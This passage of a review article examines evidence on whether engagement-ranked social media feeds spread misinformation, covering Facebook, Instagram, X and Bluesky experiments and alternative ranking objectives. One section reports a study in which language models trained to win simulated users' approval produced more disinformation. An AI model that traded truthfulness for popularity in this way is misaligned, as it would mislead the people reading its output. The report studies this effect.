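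A more serious limit is that the labels describe sources, not claims. Among 400 posts whose claims a language model rated, the threshold moved misleading posts down slightly less than others. Li and Gao also found that 851 posts with Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write, relied less on one-click reactions than similar posts without notes. This may be because misleading posts draw replies from people who want to correct them. Li and Gao therefore do not present the threshold as a way to detect misinformation.

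Li and Gao also assume that replies are thoughtful, but people also reply to posts they object to, as the earlier evidence on users' values and ragebait suggests. A threshold on replies could therefore favour posts that start arguments. When they repeated the analysis with three other ways of dividing actions into fast and slow, the threshold still reduced exposure to low-credibility posts. This supports their finding about sources, but it does not show that replies are thoughtful. In their data, accounts with reply-heavy engagement also tended to have more followers, so the threshold might partly work by favouring established accounts.

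### Why Facebook's ranked feed showed fewer untrustworthy sources

The main contrary evidence comes from a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting American users to either the normal ranked feed or a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

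On Facebook, chronological order raised the share of the average feed that came from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 per cent, from 2.6 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Even if the chronological group on Facebook saw a fifth fewer posts, in line with its drop in time spent, it would have seen about a third more untrustworthy posts in total. On Instagram, the share rose by 22.1 per cent, from 1.3 per cent of the feed.

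Facebook's ranked feed contained less from untrustworthy sources than its chronological feed, but more uncivil content. Uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent when people switched to the chronological feed. Judging the ranked feed's reliability by its tone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

Facebook's engagement-ranked feed showed less unreliable material than a feed sorted by time. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes this to Facebook's demotion of sources that repeatedly share misinformation, which has no effect in a feed sorted by time. Guess and colleagues counted a source as untrustworthy once it had at least two reports against it, so their count probably included many sources that Facebook was already demoting. The experiment therefore tests the whole ranking system, including demotions, rather than predicted engagement alone.

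Other differences between the feeds may have contributed. Facebook's ranking favoured posts from close friends, who often post about their own lives, while a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. The chronological feed also showed more political content, but the 15.2 per cent increase is far too small to explain a 68.8 per cent rise in untrustworthy sources.

A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and left the ranking otherwise unchanged. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent. Facebook's ranking score included predicted reshares, and much of this content came from reshares, so the result gives some support to critics of engagement ranking. But political news of all kinds fell by more than half, and Guess noted that trustworthy sources were more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones.

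### The emergency measures of 2020

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that the ranked feed in this experiment was not Facebook's usual one. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces exposure to misinformation, when some of the reduction may have come from the emergency changes.

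To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data on views of links from more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24 per cent lower than usual. This period overlapped a little over half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the temporary changes may have caused a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

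If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent drop and applied throughout the experiment, they would account for about half of the difference between the two feeds. By this rough calculation, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4 per cent of the ranked feed without the measures (2.6 divided by 0.76), compared with about 4.4 per cent of the chronological feed. The ranked feed would still have contained about 22 per cent less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less.

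This estimate combines two metrics. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of widely shared links and used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts by sources with repeated reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the true drop was more than 24 per cent. Facebook was also moderating aggressively before election day, so even the earlier weeks of the experiment may not represent its normal ranking. The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

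Guess and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used during the study, and they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues quote this acknowledgement but reply that the comparison feed changed during the experiment. Either way, the figures describe Facebook in the last months of 2020 and may not hold for other times. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that the company's ranking of news kept changing for years afterwards.

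The experiment would have another limit even if Facebook had changed nothing. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains that people in the chronological group still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If ranking led a friend to find and reshare a false story, that story could appear in a chronological feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that are independent from one person to the next and are poor at showing what happens in a complex system. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers might post more often to stay near the top, and users might reshare different things. An experiment that changes only a small group's feeds cannot measure these effects.

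### Which claims hold where

The main results use different platforms and baselines:

| Platform and period | What researchers compared | Result for unreliable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Seven platforms, mostly January 2024 | The same user's links to the worst and best news sites | About 7% more engagement for the worst |
| X, 2024 election posts, simulated | The weighted sum with the same sum plus a threshold on replies and quotes | About 5 to 9% more exposure under the weighted sum |
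| Facebook, September to December 2020 | The ranked feed, with demotions and emergency measures, with a chronological feed | About 41% less in the ranked feed |
| Instagram, September to December 2020 | The ranked feed with a chronological feed | About 18% less in the ranked feed |

The results for X and Facebook could both be true of a single platform. Its ranked feed might show fewer unreliable sources than a chronological feed, because the platform demotes them, and still show more than it would with a better formula.

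On the seven platforms in early 2024, people responded slightly more to a user's unreliable links than to the same user's other links, so a formula that rewards likes and reshares would tend to favour unreliable ones. But ranked feeds do not always contain more unreliable news than chronological ones, since Facebook's contained less in late 2020. The demotions may explain that whole difference, so it does not show that ranking by engagement protects people from unreliable news. Facebook's result also may not hold for X, whose ranked feed shows less from traditional news organisations.

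To separate the effect of predicted engagement from that of demotions, a platform could compare groups of users who see its normal ranked feed, the same feed without demotions, or a chronological feed. If the feed without demotions contained more unreliable news than the chronological one, predicted engagement would be the likely cause. Platforms that already run long feed experiments could add this test. The test would also need to check individual claims, because a feed can contain fewer links to unreliable sites but just as many misleading posts.

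## What ranked feeds change in beliefs, attitudes and the supply of posts

A false post misinforms only the people who come to believe it. Many users scroll past it, and others reject it or already agreed with it. *The cultural ecology of social media* (2026) criticises research on misinformation for assuming that exposure directly changes beliefs. Political beliefs depend heavily on people's social and economic circumstances, and propaganda rarely changes people's minds. A convincing argument from someone they trust is more likely to persuade them.

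Repetition is still some reason to expect an effect. People tend to rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before, even when they know it may be false, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, the effect extends to news headlines and is particularly strong where people see claims quickly and repeatedly, as they do in a feed. A ranking system that keeps showing a popular falsehood could therefore make it more believable, even if no single post would persuade anyone.

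To show that a feed changes beliefs, researchers have to assign feeds at random, because people who distrust vaccines tend to follow accounts that attack them. They also have to ask about true claims as well as false ones. Someone who has become suspicious of everything will reject more falsehoods but will be no better at telling them from truths. And the experiment must be large. With n people in each of two groups, and the usual statistical conventions, researchers have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of

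**d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)**

where d is in standard deviations (SD). With 8,000 people in each group, d is about 0.04. With 200 in each group it is 0.28, so the experiment would probably miss a small effect.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to people's beliefs when such sources mostly disappear from their feeds. It was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. A source again counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice.

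The researchers first measured exposure to untrustworthy sources among all active adult users in the United States. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu gives the main figures in an article for the University of Technology Sydney. These sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and 0.1 per cent on Instagram. But about 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23 per cent, received nearly 80 per cent of all the content from these sources, roughly 13 times as much per account as the rest. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

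For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers then removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part. Exposure fell by about 70 per cent. They had chosen ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

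With a sample of this size, the experiment should have detected an average effect of about 0.04 SD, or 0.06 if the participants were split evenly between the two platforms. This is good evidence that these sources did not shift the average user's beliefs much in three months. The evidence is weaker for heavy consumers, because if participants resembled the whole population, only about 400 came from the most exposed 2.5 per cent, or 200 in each group.

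The change to people's feeds was also small. Over three months, a Facebook user in the experiment lost about three of the 250 posts they would have seen each day. Some of those posts were presumably true, since untrustworthy sources also publish true claims, and many were probably about claims the survey did not cover. Switching to a chronological feed in the companion experiment changed exposure by a similar amount, so it is unsurprising that Guess and colleagues found no measurable effect on political attitudes either.

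Rizoiu's main objection is that the researchers could remove only what Meta's system had caught. Fact-checkers published roughly 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and software matched their verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million pieces of content that year. Anything this process missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading material about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of everything the fact-checkers caught. If other topics are similar, the misleading material the experiment removed had less total impact than what it left in place.

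The comparison group's feed was also altered by the temporary election measures that Bagchi and colleagues identified, so the experiment measured the effect of removing more from a feed that Meta had already partly cleaned. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so low exposure in 2020 is weak evidence about exposure now.

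### Time on social media and telling true from false

Another way to look for an effect is to follow people over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) did this with two groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study had records of app and website use for 624 people in the election group and 1,010 in the pandemic group.

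Before each survey, the researchers picked news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and whose central claim was clearly true or clearly false. Participants rated these claims on a six-point scale. The researchers turned the ratings into a score for telling true from false, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was about 0.75 in both groups. It did not vary significantly with recorded use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored very slightly higher, but Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from errors in self-reporting.

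The study used claims that were already popular, which is a strength because people had a real chance of seeing them. But time spent on a platform is a crude measure of exposure, since an hour of football clips counts the same as an hour of vaccine conspiracy theories. The study also can't separate the effect of ranking from that of social media in general, because nearly everyone on these platforms had a feed of some kind.

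Larger surveys have similar results. In 2022, Tulin and Hameleers asked 19,037 people in 19 countries about true and false statements on Russia's invasion of Ukraine for *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*. Social media use was unrelated to how well people told the true statements from the false ones, but people who got their news through messaging apps did worse. Messaging apps generally show messages in the order they arrive, so if getting news through them does make people worse at this, engagement ranking is probably not the reason.

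Experiments in which people give up social media altogether have found both good and bad effects on what they know. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which people's political knowledge became less accurate after they left Facebook for a month. In a 2020 study, people who left knew less about current events but were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. People seem to have been getting both news and some misinformation from Facebook.

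Posts in a feed can change factual beliefs under some conditions. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, ran 48 field studies that used Instagram advertisements to show verified information to people who do not read news. Their beliefs about subjects such as climate change and vaccines became more accurate. The studies were quasi-experiments, which control for other differences between people less well than fully randomised trials do. The advertisements also covered particular topics and targeted people who knew little about them, whereas the posts that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed covered whatever their sources published.

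### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on Facebook and Instagram removed something from the feeds of people who were used to ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X, of whom 24 per cent already used the chronological feed and 76 per cent the algorithmic one, "For You". They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

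Switching the algorithm on moved several political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on them:

| Percentage who | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
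| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After people switched the algorithm on, their opinions shifted by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Each estimate is imprecise. The true shift on Ukraine's president, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. The evidence is stronger for an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, which moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

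A small sample does not explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. About 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, roughly three times as many as started on the chronological one. If switching it off had moved opinions back by 0.12 SD, the researchers would almost certainly have detected the change, but they estimated a shift of 0.02 SD in the other direction. The table also shows that people who switched the algorithm on ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along.

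Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who turns the algorithm on starts to see posts by political activists they don't follow. If they follow one, they will see that activist's posts whichever feed they use. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to, so their chronological feed still shows posts from many of the same accounts.

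The researchers checked part of this directly by comparing the chronological feeds that people in both groups had, or would have had, after the experiment. Any lasting difference between these feeds must come from whom people follow. Among people who started with a chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not switch. There was no such difference before the experiment.

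This evidence supports the explanation without proving it. The comparison of feeds uses data from the few hundred people who installed the researchers' browser software. The evidence shows that people changed which accounts they followed and that the change lasted, but not that the new follows caused the change in opinion. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default, for example by caring more about control, and may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for personality.

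The Meta experiments estimated what would happen if long-term users lost the ranked feed, so they did not estimate what the feed had already done. If ranking has most of its effect early, by shaping whom people follow, then turning it off for three months will change little even where its total effect is large.

None of these findings directly concerns accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues asked mainly about priorities and opinions, most of which are not true or false. Their closest evidence on information quality is the types of account that X favoured. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, posts by political activists 27 per cent more often and posts by entertainment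 accounts about 22 per cent more often. News organisations are not always more accurate than activists, but a reader who sees less professional reporting has fewer chances to come across a correction.

The study also can't show that engagement ranking caused the conservative shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits that explanation. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. If he is right, the same formula could favour the left in another country. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but because they compared two whole feeds, they can't separate the owner's influence from that of engagement ranking.

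### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more precise method changes the position of one kind of post and leaves the rest of the platform's ranking alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

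Each of the 1,256 participants was in one of two experiments. Everyone had a normal feed for three days. Over the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds in one experiment and added more of them to some people's feeds in the other. Each experiment also had a comparison group whose feeds were unchanged. The participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

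Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The plausible values range from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero, but similar results in opposite directions make chance a less likely explanation. In short surveys in the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. By the day after the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on emotions.

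The amount of content removed may help explain why a week of this changed people's feelings when three months without untrustworthy sources changed nothing measurable. Hostile posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants normally saw, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91 per cent, so it removed roughly one post in ten, compared with about one in eighty in the Facebook experiment. The participants also had a good deal of politics in their feeds, and feelings about a group may be easier to change than beliefs about facts.

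The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents, at least for a few days. It does not show that engagement ranking makes those feelings worse. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so Piccardi and colleagues infer that X's ranking probably amplifies hostile political posts. But these drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, so an engagement formula might promote political posts in general without favouring hostile ones. Moving the hostile posts also did not significantly change the time people spent on X, though the study was too small to rule out a modest change.

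### What short experiments on individuals miss

Like the Meta studies, the experiments on X changed only a small group's feeds, so they could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a person's belief in a falsehood is

**B = a + b·F + c·M**

where F is 1 if this person has an engagement-ranked feed and 0 if not, and M is the share of all users who have one. The number a is the belief the person would have without any ranking, b is the effect of their own feed, and c is the effect of everyone else's. If researchers switch a few thousand people to another feed, F changes for them but M stays almost the same for everybody. The difference between the groups is therefore b. If the platform dropped engagement ranking altogether, beliefs would change by b + c. An experiment that finds b close to zero reveals nothing about c, which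 includes what friends pass on, what journalists pick up from the platform and what people decide to post.

Short trials also miss effects that build up over years, and they can miss serious effects on a few people. If a ranked feed led one person in a thousand to threaten an election official, an experiment with 8,000 people in each group would contain about eight extra cases. Average attitudes would hardly change, and a survey would probably not include a question about threats.

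### What ranking teaches the people who post

Researchers have discussed posters' reactions more than any other part of c. In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and argues that because it rewards some messages, people who post learn "what travels", which gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Experiments could then find little short-term persuasion even if ranking were making the whole supply of posts worse, because both groups would be reading from that same supply.

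The political scientist Kevin Munger had made a similar argument in a blog post about the Meta experiments, writing that the effect of audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest". This feedback could change what gets posted in two ways. People who post may learn from their results and imitate what did well. Or they may keep the same style, but those whose style suits the ranking formula gain an audience and post more, while the others give up.

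Suppose a share x₀ of posts is false to begin with, and a false post earns r times the engagement of a true one. If posters adjust after each round of feedback, the share after t rounds is given by

**xₜ / (1 − xₜ) = r^(s·t) · x₀ / (1 − x₀)**

Here s is how strongly posters respond to engagement. At s = 1 they shift their output in proportion to the engagement each kind of post earned, and at s = 0 they ignore it. This example uses r = 1.07, the gap that Mosleh and colleagues found between links to the worst and the best news sites, and an invented starting share of 2 per cent for false posts. With s = 1, that share reaches 3.9 per cent after ten rounds and 7.3 per cent after twenty, so a gap too small to matter in one person's feed more than triples the share of false posts. With s = 0.1, the share after twenty rounds is only 2.3 per cent. If the platform demoted false posts so that they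 earned 10 per cent less engagement than true ones, twenty rounds at s = 1 would cut their share to about 0.25 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on how strongly posters respond and on what the platform rewards after its demotions. There is good reason to think posters respond to some extent. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's page of popular posts, cites research on YouTube creators who change how they make videos to try to suit an algorithm they cannot see. Some Facebook users learned enough about the feed's weights to push posts up by commenting with a single full stop. Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that people share less misinformation when they get feedback on whether others trust their posts, rather than only likes.

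But posters can respond to engagement without becoming less truthful. They can attract a larger audience with jokes, pets or celebrity news, and X's algorithm did favour entertainment accounts in 2023. A newspaper also has a reputation to protect, and a few extra likes are not worth damaging it. Posters can also learn from likes without ranking. On Mastodon, which is chronological, they can still see which of their posts did well. Ranking probably strengthens this effect by giving successful posts a much larger audience, but to measure its contribution researchers would have to compare posters on ranked and unranked feeds.

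A direct test exists for language models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated users, played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the winning posts. In the other, it also learned to predict the users' comments on both. El and Zou ran the same procedure on campaign statements for election candidates, with simulated voters. A further language model then checked the results for disinformation:

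| Percentage of texts with disinformation | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |

The paper's summary reports that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, but this result is for Qwen only. After training on winners and comments, Qwen's posts beat its earlier ones in 57.5 per cent of contests, and their disinformation nearly tripled from a low level. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, with a 52.4 per cent win rate, but reduced their disinformation by more than a quarter. The two models' posts ended with similar rates of disinformation. In campaign statements, disinformation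 rose for both models.

Some of the errors were slight. An article on a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, but one trained model's post said 80. The simulated users saw only the two posts, so they had no way to reward the accurate number. People reading a real feed are usually in the same position, which is one reason to take the result seriously. But El and Zou tested human judges only on sales pitches, and those judges preferred the trained model's version 56 per cent of the time. The models also had no reputation to lose, and users chose between two texts without a ranking system. The experiment shows that rewarding popularity can produce falsehoods that nobody asked for, but does not always do so.

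To test the supply argument on people, a platform could randomly choose some posters and change how its formula rewards them. It might add an accuracy term to the scores of their posts for a year, then compare what they write with what posters under the unchanged formula write. Posters watch and copy each other, so some of the change would spread to the comparison group and make the effect look smaller. Changing the formula for whole countries or language communities would reduce that problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

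## Other ranking objectives and what they cost

Platforms have alternatives to engagement ranking besides a chronological feed. They can rank posts by what users say they want, by how reliable the sources are, or by whether people who usually disagree with each other both approve of them. Companies and researchers have tested versions of all three.

### Limiting the most extreme users

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and ten colleagues used this to compare three feeds around the November 2024 American election, and reported the results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of the feeds for eight weeks. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating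 X and Meta. The second was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small group of extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3 per cent increase after the election for political posts alone. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language, so an increase of that size would take a typical feed from about 25 to about 39 political posts per 100.

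People with the engagement feed also overestimated how hostile their network was to the other party, and they were worse at judging how others felt about toxic posts. (The two accounts disagree about the direction of this last error. Northwestern University reports that people thought others minded toxic posts less than they did, and Kellogg Insight that people thought others minded them more.)

The third feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The researchers detected no loss of engagement, since people with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, which suggests that a small, very active minority produces most of the signals that push such posts up. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment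 measured the tone of posts, not whether they were true. It also ran for eight weeks, which is short for measuring whether people keep coming back, and that matters more to a platform than likes.

The values built into the third feed depend on how it works, and descriptions of it differ again. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Brady said that it only evens out whose voices people hear and makes no decision about content. Northwestern University adds that the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Showing less from the accounts that post most puts equal treatment of people ahead of equal treatment of posts, a choice that the designer of a random feed also faces. Making toxic posts rarer involves a judgment about how people should talk to each other.

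### Surveys, source quality and long-term use

Companies usually keep the engagement score and add other terms to it. Jonathan Stray, who helped to write the working group's paper on non-engagement signals, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that no platform had ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. In simplified form, the score becomes

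**S(u, p) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(u, p) + w_A · A(u, p) + w_Q · Q(p)**

Here A is the system's prediction of how user u would answer a survey question about post p, and Q is a quality score that is the same for every user. The weights w_A and w_Q set how much engagement the platform will give up for a better survey answer or a higher quality score.

Quality scores come from paid raters, from software that learns from their ratings, or from facts about the source. Cunningham and colleagues list several measures that Facebook has used. One measures how much traffic a website attracts on its own, and another how central the site is in the network of links between sites. Both make it harder to set up a site purely to collect clicks from Facebook. They also favour established publishers, so an accurate new local paper would score badly until other sites linked to it.

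Using surveys in ranking has improved information quality in at least one test. In 2020 Facebook spent 15 days ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The survey apparently did better than engagement alone for political posts, although users often rate misinformation highly. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "X" that removes a post. Using the model's predictions raised the survey score for helping people understand political issues by 3.9 per cent and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent.

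A platform can also change the weights for one subject only. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted that people would comment on or share them, and two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also rank political and health posts differently. Somebody has to decide which posts count as political, and publishers who cover politics may lose some of their audience.

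Ranking purely by survey answers would have its own bias, since the feed that Milli and colleagues built this way contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Bagchi and colleagues found that views of untrustworthy news fell after the 2020 election, which suggests that ranking by source quality is a more direct way to improve accuracy.

How much engagement a company loses depends on when it measures. Facebook's quality rules reduced post views by a fraction of a per cent at first, but had raised activity two years later. Such reversals are unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, including people from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change which helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. In 95 per cent of 200 tests, Netflix would have made the same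 launch decision after two weeks as after two months. But the participants named changes to content quality as one of the three main exceptions, along with pricing and efforts to get more money from online game players.

An experiment by Microsoft on its search engine, Bing, shows how a reversal can happen. Microsoft deliberately gave some users less relevant results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, which would appear as a gain in a simple count of activity, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

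Even when the direction is right, a short test can miss most of the effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows smoothly towards a final size E, its size after t months is

**E(t) = E · (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)**

A two-week test would then capture about 29 per cent of the final effect, and a three-month test 87.5 per cent. A quality term that will eventually bring in more daily users may therefore look useless after two weeks, while the loss of clicks shows up immediately. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people to accept worse figures now for something that might help in two years.

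Pinterest, where users collect and share images, measures one such delayed benefit, that of showing new posts. New posts have no record of engagement, so showing them usually means passing over older posts that are more likely to do well. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a long-running test in which one group of users sees no new posts. The comparison group loses the same number of posts, chosen at random, so both groups have equally many posts available and differ only in how new those posts are. Pinterest found that the long-term gain in retention from showing new posts outweighs the initial loss.

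A company could set every weight to whatever value keeps the most users in the long run, to try to avoid arguing about what a reply or a survey answer is worth. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody agrees on how to do this. The method would take many large, long experiments, and ordinary usage records are misleading because people who engage a lot differ in other ways from people who do not. Even if it worked, accuracy would matter only to the extent that it kept users coming back.

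### Ranking by declared values

Epstein and colleagues found that X tended to promote posts that fitted its users' values less well. One remedy is to let users say which values they want to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, presented at the CHI computing conference in 2026, does this with the same 19 basic values as the Epstein study. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed these values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

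The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its pictures and links, and scores it on every value from 0 (no support) to 6 (strong support). The researchers compared these scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model was off the human average by 0.95 points, slightly less than a typical human rater, who was off by 1.07. An error of nearly a point on a seven-step scale is large enough to put many similar posts in the wrong order.

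Users then set a slider for each value from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each of the post's scores by the matching weight and adds up the results. As an invented example, suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about volunteers at a food bank scores 4 for caring and 0 for the other two, for a total of 4. A post about a founder who beat the competition scores 1 for caring, 6 for achievement and 2 for power, for a total of 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. The system ranks the food bank post higher, no matter how many people are likely to click on the post about the founder.

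In the first experiment, 141 people compared two feeds made from their own X posts and tried to tell which one favoured a value they held strongly. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In the second, 250 people used sliders to choose the values themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. The combined effect of several values is evidently hard to see, even for the person who chose them.

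The researchers compared the order of posts in the new feeds with X's order for 47 people who could use all 19 sliders. The two orders were almost unrelated. Their average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means that about 53 per cent of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. This does not show that the new feeds were better, because a random shuffle would also have a tau near zero. X had also already picked every post in the comparison for the user's engagement-ranked feed, so the sliders could only reorder those posts.

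Each person tried the system in a single session, so neither experiment measured how such feeds would affect engagement with the platform. Low take-up may be a bigger obstacle, because on most platforms only a few per cent of users change any ranking setting beyond choosing whom to follow. Everyone else would get the slider positions that the platform chose as defaults.

People who do use the sliders may cut themselves off from views they dislike. Someone who values tradition can turn tolerance down to −1, and posts that argue for tolerance will rank lower. The researchers suggest limiting how far users can move a value from the population norm, or mixing in widely appreciated posts that express opposing values. Either measure would override some of what users asked for, so the platform would again be deciding how much disagreement is good for people.

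Truthfulness is not one of Schwartz's 19 values, so a false appeal to help a kidnapped child could score 6 for caring and go to the top of the feed of someone who values caring. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* does include accuracy in its list of about thirty values, along with others that can conflict with it, such as entertainment and self-expression. Choosing which list to build into the sliders is therefore a value judgment made before any user adjusts them.

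### Ranking by agreement across divides

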